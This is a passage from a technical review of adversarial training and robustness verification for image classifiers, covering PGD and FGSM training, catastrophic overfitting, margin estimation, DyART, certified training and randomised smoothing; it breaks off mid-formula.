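Ding and colleagues inferred from the theorem that training at a large radius should start with a smaller one. Margins are close to zero early in training, so a large radius exceeds nearly all of them. The group tested a version of PGD training in which the radius grows linearly from zero over the first 50 epochs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their combined direct and transfer attacks.

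| Training radius | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255, fixed | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| 16/255, reached gradually | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% | 6.54% |
| 24/255, fixed | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| 24/255, reached gradually | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% |

Training failed completely with a fixed radius of 24/255. A network that gives every image the same label would score 10%. Increasing the radius gradually produced a usable network that was slightly more robust at 16/255 than the networks trained for that radius. At 24/255 it gained nothing, scoring 9.66% compared with 9.69%.

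Ding and colleagues took these results to confirm their theory. The results fit it, but they are not evidence of a poor search, because the failed network's accuracy hardly changed under attack and so there were few misclassified points for PGD to miss. A network that cannot yet classify heavily perturbed images may instead reduce its loss by ignoring the input. Increasing the radius gradually also does not guarantee that PGD will work well on the finished network, as transfer attacks on the MNIST network trained this way showed.

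### The speed of the boundary

An update can reduce an image's margin even if that image is in the batch. Xu and colleagues measure this with the speed of the boundary relative to the image, which is the rate at which the margin changes during training. If θ′ is the rate at which training changes the weights, their earlier formula for the change in the margin gives

speed = ∇_θ m(x̂) · θ′ / ‖∇_x m(x̂)‖_q.

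A positive speed means that the boundary is moving away from the image. In a batch of n images, gradient descent sets

θ′ = −(1/n) Σⱼ ∇_θ L(θ, xⱼ + δⱼ, yⱼ).

Each image contributes only one of the n terms, so the other terms can push the boundary near that image the wrong way. The image's own term may do the same, because the point PGD finds, xⱼ + δⱼ, is usually not the nearest boundary point.

Xu and colleagues computed these speeds for two partly trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. One had received ordinary training and had 0% robust accuracy, and the other had received adversarial training and had 42%. They applied one update of ten-step PGD training at 8/255 to each network and examined the images it classified correctly. Among the images with margins below 8/255, the boundary was moving towards 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, making these already vulnerable images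 more vulnerable.

The margins in this experiment are estimates from 100 iterations of the FAB attack. Xu and colleagues kept only the boundary points that passed their test for being locally nearest, so each speed describes one piece of the boundary, and a closer piece may be moving differently. They also note that the nearest point can jump to a distant part of the boundary as the weights change. Overestimated margins could also have kept some vulnerable images out of the group below 8/255. The 29% estimate, which covers two single updates, could therefore be too high or too low.

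The experiment doesn't show how much of the conflict came from PGD. Some would remain with an exact search, because different images can require incompatible changes to the weights. Computing each speed from the image's own gradient alone would show how often the point PGD found caused the conflict.

### How training can weaken the search

Adversarial training minimises the loss L(θ, x + δ̂(θ), y), where δ̂(θ) is the perturbation that PGD finds for weights θ. The weights determine both the class scores at every point and the gradients that PGD follows. The loss can therefore fall either because the network has become robust or because PGD now ends at harmless points.

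A normal update treats δ̂ as fixed, so it isn't designed to steer PGD towards harmless points. But if an update happens to have that effect, the recorded loss falls and nothing in the objective reverses the change. The next update then trains the network on weaker perturbations, so the network can more easily become vulnerable elsewhere in the ball.

The result is gradient masking. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) summarises 2018 work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner on a type of masking called obfuscated gradients. This type includes operations without a useful derivative, gradients that vary randomly, and gradients that vanish or become extremely large. Many defences had these properties unintentionally and appeared robust until researchers designed attacks to get around them. Masking can also distort direct estimates of the margin. Zhang, Chang and colleagues cite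 evidence that it made an earlier estimate, CLEVER, too large.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The clearest example of training that makes its own search fail comes from single-step attacks. To avoid the computation PGD's many steps require, researchers have tried to train with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step and doesn't check any point between its start and its end. Suppose the step has length 1 and the logit margin at distance s along it is 1 − 6s + 6s². The network misclassifies the points from about s = 0.21 to s = 0.79, but at s = 1 the logit margin is 1 again, the same as at the input. FGSM therefore finds no misclassified point, while PGD with steps of 0.25 finds one on its first step.

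Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. This is more likely if FGSM starts at the image itself instead of at a random point nearby, or if its step is too large. It also depends on the length of training and the learning-rate schedule. Wong and colleagues partly rescued such runs by checking PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopping when it collapsed. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same failure with one-step DeepFool, so it is not specific to FGSM.

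In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. The table compares the last copy saved before the model collapsed with the next one.

| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
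| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

After the collapse, the model's accuracy against three-step PGD with steps of 2/255 was 86%, higher than its accuracy without an attack. A weak attack can therefore make the collapse look like an improvement.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged network's accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the event. He then tested points on the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, repeating the training attack at each point. For copies saved after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value along this line, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. This is direct evidence that the loss is nearly the same for a robust network and a collapsed one if the search is weak enough.

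The images lost their robustness at different times, with about 16% of the initially robust validation images failing at least 100 batches before the median one. Images with small logit margins in the healthy network tended to fail first. The order of failure was similar in a second training run, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, varied the length of the FGSM step on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although the smaller perturbation should be easier to resist. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists only some perturbation sizes. An image's true margin can thus be under 2/255 even when the training attack fails to fool the network at 8/255.

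### Detecting and preventing the collapse

If the logit margin were linear inside the ball, its gradient would be the same everywhere and one step would be enough. Differences between gradients are therefore a sign that one step may not be enough. Teymourian and colleagues compute the cosine between the loss gradient at the start of the FGSM step and the gradient at the attacked point. Training already computes nearly everything this requires. In one run, the cosine began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

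Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier used the same idea in GradAlign, a training penalty on differences between gradients at neighbouring points. Teymourian and colleagues instead vary the length of the FGSM step so that the network cannot fit a single length, and they adapt the maximum length to the curvature of the loss. They report that this prevented the collapse on every dataset and architecture they tested.

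Other remedies repair the network after the search has failed. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a few batches of PGD training could restore a collapsing network. It argues that random starts work mainly by helping training recover, and that they still fail occasionally. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than eight points. His base method, which also penalises differences between the outputs on original and attacked images, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without this reset and in none of four with it. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually collapses too.

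PGD checks are not completely reliable either. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, validation accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high although the network had lost its robustness on test images. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports a similar case for ELLE, a single-step method that encourages a locally linear loss. The three CIFAR-10 networks trained with ELLE averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Those AutoAttack figures fit two networks near 47% and one near 3%.

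Besides overshoot and curvature, a single step can fail by changing the wrong pixels when the attack may change only a limited number of them. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training Against ℓ0 Bounded Perturbations* (2025) attributes catastrophic overfitting in this setting to poorly chosen locations.

### Robust overfitting is a different problem

Adversarially trained networks can also show robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but declines on test images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this gradual decline with the sudden fall to near 0% in catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting is a gap between robust accuracy on training and test data, so it could occur even with an exact search.

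Running a strong attack on the training images distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. After catastrophic overfitting, the network fails on the training images as well as on test images, because the attack used in training had been missing misclassified points near the training images. After robust overfitting, the network still resists the strong attack on the training images. Early stopping can help with both problems, so its success does not show which one a network had.

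### Imbalanced gradients

Gradients can steer PGD in a poor direction even when they don't vanish or vary randomly. To make the network misclassify an image, an attack has to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, z_max, above the correct class's score, z_y. The gradient of z_max − z_y is the sum of two gradients, one that raises z_max and one that lowers z_y. Ma and colleagues call these two gradients imbalanced when one dominates the other and points in a worse direction.

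Their example has one input coordinate and a perturbation limit of 2. At the start, moving right lowers the correct class's score quickly, while moving left raises the wrong class's score slowly. An attack that maximizes the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score therefore goes right and ends at +2, where the prediction is still correct. The misclassified points are on the left, and an attack that only raised the wrong class's score would have found them.

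Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance in a network using the input coordinates where the gradients of the wrong score z_max and the correct score z_y have opposite signs. They sum the absolute gradient of z_max − z_y over the coordinates where the wrong score's gradient is larger, do the same where the correct score's gradient is larger, and divide the greater sum by the smaller. Their Margin Decomposition attack uses only one of the two scores for its first 20 steps and their difference for the remaining 80. The score used in the first 20 steps alternates from one restart to the next.

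They suspected that one cause was label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class less than full probability and to spread the rest evenly over the other classes. To test this, they trained otherwise identical networks with and without label smoothing.

| Training | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
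| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised robust accuracy after adversarial training by 5.8 points when measured with PGD, but accuracy under the better attack did not improve. Because only the smoothing changed, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated defences. The FastAT Benchmark applies label smoothing to every method, so its AutoAttack results are safer to compare than its PGD results.

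Ma and colleagues also found signs of imbalance in MMA training. They suggest that repeatedly pushing away the closest boundary makes the distances to the other classes more equal, which has an effect like label smoothing. This, along with the flat loss surface that Ding and colleagues observed, could contribute to PGD's failures on MMA-trained networks.

### PGD-trained networks under stronger attacks

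Standard adversarial training with several PGD steps has held up much better than single-step training and many of its variants. Ma and colleagues tested 17 published CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255, first with 100-step PGD with five restarts and then with AutoAttack. The table shows some of the results.

| Training | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.45% | 0.9 |
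| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.54% | 2.4 |
| Standard with early stopping | 55.80% | 52.34% | 3.5 |
| MMA | 47.96% | 41.51% | 6.5 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 34.19% | 26.4 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 36.65% | 32.7 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 36.46% | 36.6 |

Adversarial interpolation, which trains with altered labels as well as altered images, scored almost 28 points above standard training under PGD but eight points below it under AutoAttack. For standard training, the stronger attacks found few adversarial examples that PGD had missed. PGD's reliability therefore varies between networks, and its large failures were mostly on networks trained with methods that changed the labels or the training perturbations.

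Adding more steps to the same attack also tends to change little. *MemLoss* (2025) combined its own method with TRADES and measured a robust accuracy of 52.10% at both 500 and 1,000 PGD steps. This shows that PGD had converged, but it may not have found the worst point in the ball, since longer runs can return to the same local minimum. Agreement with AutoAttack is better evidence because AutoAttack includes different losses and a gradient-free search.

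Training with PGD differs from single-step training partly because PGD computes a new gradient after each short step. FGSM can step over a dip in the logit margin halfway to the edge of the ball, but PGD is likely to find it. PGD fails only if the network's gradients point the wrong way over a larger part of the ball than for FGSM.

Recent results do not establish how many steps are enough. In tests on data with very unequal class sizes, *TAET* (2025) reported 19.77% accuracy under AutoAttack after training with five PGD steps and 31.17% after ten. Robust accuracy kept improving up to about 30 steps under some attacks, but an epoch then took 208 seconds instead of 85, and the paper recommends ten steps as a compromise.

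The FastAT Benchmark suggests that good safeguards can replace most of the search steps. It trained every method on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and schedule, and kept each network's checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD.

| Training | Time (seconds) | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,996 | 42.49% | 37.28% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 5,612 | 52.87% | 47.99% |
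| LIET (single-step) | 2,605 | 55.97% | 49.99% |
| NuAT (single-step) | 2,937 | 54.63% | 50.10% |
| PGD | 6,954 | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 7,027 | 54.17% | 50.49% |

NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on original and perturbed images, and LIET removes label information during training. Both came within about half a point of the best PGD network in less than half the time. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.62% for another single-step method on the same benchmark. The basic version of that method takes only 2% longer to train than FGSM, but reaching 49.62% also required a noisy start and a term that keeps the outputs consistent.

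On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, however, NuAT reached only 14.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.90% for PGD training with averaged weights. Pan found that the strength of NuAT's penalty, which helps on CIFAR-10, causes the failure on CIFAR-100. A safeguard tuned on one dataset can therefore fail on another, although PGD training with averaged weights did well on both.

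## Lower bounds and corrections

An attack gives only an upper bound on the margin, however long it runs. Researchers have tried to avoid overestimating the margin by aiming the attack at a boundary slightly nearer than the real one, by proving that a ball around the input contains no misclassified point, and by shrinking the attack's estimate by an amount learned from exact margins. Only the proof guarantees a lower bound, and training with it usually lowers the classifier's accuracy.

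### A softened boundary

The logit margin compares the correct class's score with the highest wrong score. Xu and colleagues replace the highest wrong score with a smooth function of all the wrong scores, which gives the soft logit margin

Φ(x) = f_y(x) − (1/β) · log Σ over k ≠ y of e^(β·f_k(x)).

Let M be the highest wrong score. The sum has K − 1 terms and the largest is e^(βM), so the sum lies between e^(βM) and (K − 1)e^(βM). Taking logarithms and dividing by β puts the smooth function between M and M + log(K − 1)/β. Hence

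m(x) − log(K − 1)/β ≤ Φ(x) ≤ m(x).

The soft boundary is the set of points where Φ = 0, and the soft margin is the distance from the input to it. At the nearest point on the true boundary, m is zero, so Φ is zero or negative. If Φ is positive at the input, it must reach zero somewhere on the straight line between the input and that point, so the soft margin is at most the true margin.

With ten classes and β = 5, the setting Xu and colleagues use, Φ and m differ by at most 0.44. With the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, the gap can reach 1.06. MMA training uses the same function with β = 1, so its gap can reach 2.2 with ten classes. These gaps are in score units, and the distances they correspond to depend on how fast the scores change near the boundary.

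In the earlier example with classes A and B, the true margin is 1, and the soft margin is 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.9997 at β = 5. An exact search for the soft boundary would thus underestimate the true margin by 12% at β = 1 and by 0.03% at β = 5. A poor search can still overestimate it. For example, at β = 1, one gradient step followed by a line search reaches the soft boundary at a distance of 1.65. The recorded distance can therefore be larger or smaller than the true margin, and it is impossible to tell which from the result alone.

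Xu and colleagues argue that increasing the soft margins will also increase the true ones, but this doesn't always follow. Multiplying every score by five has the same effect on the soft boundary as raising β from 1 to 5. In the example, this would increase the soft margin by 13% but leave the true margin at 1. The gain from scaling is limited because the soft margin cannot exceed the true one.

Softening also doesn't prevent the search from stopping at a local minimum. With two classes, log(K − 1) is zero and the softened boundary coincides with the original one, so in the one-unit ReLU example the search still returns −2 instead of 1.

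### DyART

Xu and colleagues built their training method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training or DyART, on the soft boundary. After ten epochs of ordinary training, it minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/n) Σ h(Rᵢ),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss on unperturbed images and Rᵢ is the estimated soft margin. The second sum covers only images with Φ(xᵢ) > 0. The cost of a margin is

h(R) = e^(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

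This loss term falls as the margin grows, and falls fastest when the margin is small. So when different images require conflicting changes to the weights, increasing a small margin reduces the loss more than increasing a large one by the same amount.

DyART runs 20 steps of a modified FAB attack to find the soft boundary. The soft boundary has one equation for all the rival classes, so each step needs a single gradient instead of one per class. DyART then keeps only the points that are close to the boundary and whose gradient signs are roughly consistent with a locally nearest point. About 95% of the points pass both checks.

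For a point x̂ that passes, the gradient of the cost with respect to the weights is

−e^(−αR) · ∇_θ Φ(x̂) / ‖∇_x Φ(x̂)‖_q.

This is the earlier formula for the change in the margin, applied to the soft boundary and multiplied by the slope of h. Training does not require differentiating through the search.

An overestimate of R lowers the image's weight, e^(−αR), and if it pushes R past r₀, it removes the image from robust training altogether, as in MMA training. The condition Φ > 0 can also exclude vulnerable images, because an image that the network classifies correctly by less than 0.44 may have a negative Φ and so get only the ordinary loss.

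The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for networks with the same architecture. AWP is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs.

| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| AWP | 84.27% | 70.82% | 53.92% | 35.24% | 20.40% |
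| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 19.01% | 7.55% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 69.11% | 50.14% | 31.57% | 16.98% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

DyART does far better than the other methods that rely on estimated margins or proxies for them. It beats PGD training by 1.5 points at 8/255, with nearly the same accuracy on unperturbed images. On Tiny-ImageNet it leads by about as much at 8/255, with 18.02% against 16.46%.

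### How much the better margins explain

As in the experiments with the other normalisation layer, weighting all margins below the threshold equally (α = 0) made little difference, and DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.78%. The default α = 3 is already close to equal weighting if R is measured on the same scale as the threshold of 16/255, because the weight then falls only from 1 at a margin of zero to 0.83 at the threshold. A stronger preference for small margins (α = 8) raised accuracy without an attack to 86.36% but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 to 53.93%.

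The threshold does not explain DyART's lead over MMA training either. In one run, Xu and colleagues gave DyART the same threshold as MMA training, 32/255, and it still reached 53.50% at 8/255, more than nine points above MMA training, and 26.30% at 16/255, nearly twice MMA training's figure. The remaining possible explanations are the search and its filter, the correct scaling of the gradient, the higher β and the weight λ, and no experiment separates their effects.

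The comparison with PGD training is less informative about margins. One DyART update on a ResNet-18 takes 1,171 milliseconds, compared with 531 for an update with ten-step PGD, so DyART uses more than twice the computation. DyART's updates do move the boundary in better directions. In the boundary-speed test on the ordinarily trained network, a DyART update moved the boundary closer to 15.3% of the images with margins below 4/255, compared with 29.2% for a PGD update. But the FAB attack supplied both the margins for that test and the training points, so both would omit any part of the boundary that FAB missed.

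Other changes to training have larger effects. Adding ten million generated images raised DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 to 63.89%, a gain about six times its lead over PGD training.

### Interval bounds

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that verifiers establish lower bounds on the smallest perturbation by proving that no misclassified point exists within a radius. If a verifier certifies radius r and an attack succeeds at distance d̂, then the true minimum distance d satisfies r ≤ d ≤ d̂, so the attack overestimates d by at most d̂ − r.

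The simplest verifier propagates intervals. It starts with the range of each input coordinate, from xᵢ − r to xᵢ + r, and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. A weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the top. A ReLU unit replaces negative ends of its range with zero. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no point in the ball is misclassified.

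The one-unit ReLU example has the logit margin

g(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 2.5 · max(0, x − 0.4).

For x between −r and r, with r above 0.4, the term 0.5x is at least −0.5r and the ReLU unit's output is at most r − 0.4. So

g(x) ≥ 1 − 0.5r − 2.5(r − 0.4) = 2 − 3r,

which is positive for r below 0.67. Gradient descent from the input returned a distance of 2. The two results together put the margin between 0.67 and 2, and the true value is 1.

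The interval bound is too low because it treats x as −r in one term and as +r in the other. At r = 0.9 it gives −0.7, although the lowest value of g in that range is 0.2. In a deep network, this loss of information occurs in every layer.

### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on x. Over a range from l < 0 to u > 0, the output of a ReLU unit lies on or below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

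max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, z is x − 0.4, and substituting this line makes the lower bound on g linear in x. The bound's minimum is therefore at one end of the range and equals the smaller of 1 − 0.5r and 2 − 2r. Both are positive for every r below 1, so the relaxation certifies the whole true margin. It is exact here because the line meets the ReLU function at both ends, where g is lowest. In networks with many units, the lines usually leave a gap between the bound and the true minimum. Even in this example, the solver's relaxation proved nothing over the range from −2 to 2, because the line lies farther above the ReLU function when the range is wide.

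Branch-and-bound closes the gaps by splitting on whether units are off or on, as MIPVerify does, and bounding each case separately. In the example, g is 1 + 0.5x when the unit is off and 2 − 2x when it is on, so even interval bounds are exact in each case.

Certified accuracy can depend heavily on the verifier. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) tested one network with three verifiers. Branch-and-bound certified 63.78% of the images, a less compute-intensive combination of linear relaxation and interval bounds certified 52.37%, and interval bounds alone certified none. Because an image without a certificate may still be robust, certified accuracy can underestimate robustness, whereas an attack can overestimate it.

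Bounding margins, rather than measuring accuracy at one radius, requires running a verifier repeatedly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) tests a ResNet-18 at every multiple of 1/255 up to 10/255, then at 12/255, 14/255 and 16/255, and records the largest radius at which each image is certified. This gives a lower bound on every image's margin, on a network far larger than those in UG100, but only because the network was trained to be easy to verify. Difficult verification problems often remain infeasible to solve within a reasonable budget, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

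### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Another kind of certificate uses the lower bound m(x)/L, where m(x) is the logit margin and L is an upper bound on how much it can change per unit of distance. A small L is hard to find for an ordinary network. Multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices gives a valid L, but it is usually so large that the certified radius is tiny.

A network can instead have the limit built in by constraining every layer so that it never increases the ℓ2 distance between two inputs. The whole network then doesn't increase distances either, so the difference between two class scores changes by at most √2 per unit of distance between inputs. Every correctly classified input therefore has a certified radius of m(x)/√2, which can be computed in one forward pass without a search.

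In the ReLU example, m is 1 at the input and the steepest slope anywhere is 2. Adding the absolute values of the terms' slopes gives 3, because it ignores that the slopes partly cancel.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum of the terms' slopes | Margin at least 0.33 |
| Steepest actual slope | Margin at least 0.50 |
| Interval bounds | Margin at least 0.67 |
| Linear relaxation | Margin at least 1.00 |
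| True margin | 1.00 |
| Gradient descent from the input | Margin at most 2.00 |

A global limit makes the network less flexible because it applies even where the network would need steep scores to separate similar inputs of different classes. Ding and colleagues wrote in the 2020 version of their paper that a global limit is often so strong that it harms accuracy, while a penalty applied only at the data points is too local to control the slope around them. They judged that such methods available at the time had not achieved strong robustness.

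### Certified training

Most networks are hard to verify, so certified training makes verifiability part of the objective. It computes the loss from the verifier's worst-case scores instead of from an attacked image. It therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst loss in the perturbation ball, whereas PGD training minimises a lower bound.

In the ReLU example at radius 0.9, PGD started at the input finds a logit margin of 0.55, the true minimum is 0.20, and the interval bound is −0.70. With two classes, the corresponding cross-entropy losses are 0.46, 0.60 and 1.10.

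Raising a lower bound does not necessarily raise the margin. In the MMA example, the update that lowers the slope from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the radius that interval bounds certify from 0.67 to 0.69, but shrinks the true margin from 1 to 0.95. The certified radius is still a valid lower bound after the update, while the attack's estimate moves even further from the true margin.

Interval bounds can be very loose, yet they train better networks than tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* summarises two explanations from earlier work: tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise, and training with interval bounds changes the network so that those bounds become tighter.

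*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds at 8/255. The test error under PGD was 65.23%, and the verified upper bound was 67.96%, so the true worst-case error lies within a range of less than three points. The drawback is low accuracy, since the network misclassified 50.51% of the test images even without an attack.

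Newer methods give up the guarantee during training and recover it afterwards. MTL-IBP, for example, mixes the two losses:

α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (PGD loss).

In the ReLU example, α = 0.22 would reproduce the true worst-case loss of 0.60, but no single α does so for every image. SABR, another of these methods, computes interval bounds over a small box around the point PGD found, rather than over the whole ball. Neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound, so the trained network needs a separate verifier.

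These mixtures depend less on the attack than ordinary adversarial training does. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* compared eight-step PGD with single-step FGSM in MTL-IBP and the related CC-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM did slightly better. At 2/255, PGD gave the better balance of accuracy and robustness, and leaving out the attack made the certified results clearly worse. The interval term probably compensates for some of what a weak attack misses, and it matters more at the larger radius.

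In 2026, networks produced by certified training still generally perform far worse on unperturbed images than ordinarily trained ones, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Each method has settings that trade accuracy on unperturbed images for certified accuracy, and earlier papers usually compared one setting per method. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best achievable combinations of the two and found that many published methods had been poorly tuned. After retuning, the gains of recent years looked much smaller, especially at large radii. SABR generally did best when accuracy on unperturbed images was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates.

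The newest methods change the attack-based part of the mixed loss. AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the PGD loss with a term that pulls the network's output on the attacked image towards an adversarially trained teacher's output on the original. It raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points over a variant that copies the teacher's internal features.

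### Bounds and estimates from random samples

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. It defines a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the original network predicts most often. If the probability of that class is at least p, the new classifier's prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ here is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples, and allows an error probability of 0.1%. A lower bound on p of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32. Even if all 10,000 samples agree, the bound on p is only 0.9993 and the radius is 0.80, however large the margin may be.

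The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini et al., 2023) points out that it does not extend to the underlying network, so it cannot be used to check an attack's estimate of that network's margin.

Sampling can also measure how common misclassified points are. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* calls their share of the ball the adversarial density and tests with high confidence whether it is below a chosen level. The radius at which the density becomes negligible correlated strongly with attack distances. But this radius is not a lower bound on the margin, because even at a density of one in a million, a misclassified point can lie very close to the input.

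CLEVER, a score from 2018, resembles a certificate but only estimates its lower bound. It applies the Lipschitz formula m(x)/L but estimates L from gradients at random points near the input, using extreme-value statistics to extrapolate from the largest ones. The formula requires the steepest slope in the whole neighbourhood, so if the samples miss a steep region, the estimate of L is too small and the resulting bound may exceed the margin.

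In the 3,072-coordinate version of the ReLU example, random points in an ℓ2 ball of radius 2 practically never reach the bend at 0.4, so every sampled gradient has size 0.5. Extrapolation cannot help because all the samples are equal. The estimated lower bound is therefore 1/0.5 = 2. Gradient descent also returns 2 as the upper bound, so the two bounds match even though the true margin is half that.

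CLEVER guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound on the margin, and published descriptions of it conflict. Brau and colleagues call it a lower bound whose accuracy depends strongly on the number of samples, while Zhang, Chang and colleagues call it an estimate of an upper bound. Zhang, Chang and colleagues cite Ian Goodfellow's objection, also from 2018, that gradient masking can make CLEVER overestimate the margin. For example, a network that first rounds its inputs has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER would score it as extremely robust. CLEVER's developers responded by replacing the gradient of such a step with that of a smooth approximation. This handles masking from a known input transformation, but the score still depends on which points are sampled.

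### Correcting the estimate

If an attack overestimates the distance to the decision boundary by a predictable amount, the estimate can be corrected without a stronger attack. Marro and Lombardi observe that an algorithm that always overestimates the distance by 10% would be as good as an exact one for many purposes, since its estimates could be divided by 1.1. They fit a line relating attack distances to exact distances, which offers such a correction for small networks.

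A line through the middle of the data is too high for about half of the images, however. To get a cautious estimate, they used quantile regression, which fits

d_corrected = a · d̂ + b

so that a chosen share of the true margins falls below the line. For the 1% quantile, a corrected value above the true margin costs 99 times as much in the fit as one equally far below it. The result should exceed the true margin for only 1% of images.

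The correction was tested on images left out of the fit, for 18 networks and two sets of attack settings. In 35 of the 36 cases, between 0.91% and 1.30% of the true margins fell below the corrected value, close to the intended 1%. In the remaining case, a CIFAR-10 network with pruning, the share averaged 4.14% and varied widely between parts of the data. The 99% quantile was less reliable, with an actual share as low as 89.84%.

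Marro and Lombardi designed the correction for Counter-Attack, a check that runs while a classifier is in use. It attacks every incoming input and flags the input if the estimated distance is at most ε. With an exact attack, the check flags every adversarial example within ε of a correctly classified image, because the classifier gives that original image a different label. An attack that overestimates the distance can miss some of these examples. Using a low quantile in the correction catches more of them but also causes more false alarms.

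### Where a fitted correction fails

Each of these tests used new images but the same network. The attack pool's error ranges from 0.26% to 8.76% across networks at the settings that use more computation. Dividing every MNIST distance by 1.0409, the average ratio for that dataset, would still leave distances 4.5% too high on average for the adversarially trained MNIST C network and 2.5% too low for the ordinarily trained MNIST A network. Marro and Lombardi warn that their results may not hold for other data or other defended models.

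*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a gradient-free attack with PGD in ℓ2. On an MNIST network adversarially trained in ℓ∞, robust accuracy was more than 22 points higher under PGD than under the gradient-free attack. A correction fitted to networks on which PGD works well would miss most of an error this large. Fitting a new correction requires exact margins, which solvers cannot compute for large networks.

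Training makes this worse because it changes the error being corrected. In the ReLU example, halving the attack's estimate of 2 gives exactly the true margin. After the slope update from MMA training, the estimate is 2.5 and the true margin is 0.95, so the halved value of 1.25 is 32% too high. Training on corrected distances would still reward changes that make the search overestimate more, as training on uncorrected distances does. Refitting the correction every few updates would help only if exact margins were available throughout training.

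A correction also changes only the estimated distance, not the boundary point used to estimate it. MMA training and DyART use that point to compute the update. If it is on the wrong part of the boundary, shortening the perturbation by 5% leaves the perturbation's direction unchanged. A linear correction with a positive slope also can't help methods that use only the order of the margins, because it preserves that order.

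Brau and colleagues derive a correction from geometry instead of data. They follow the gradient direction at the input until it first crosses the boundary, at distance t. For a sufficiently smooth network and an input within some distance σ of the boundary, they prove that

t/ρ < d ≤ t,

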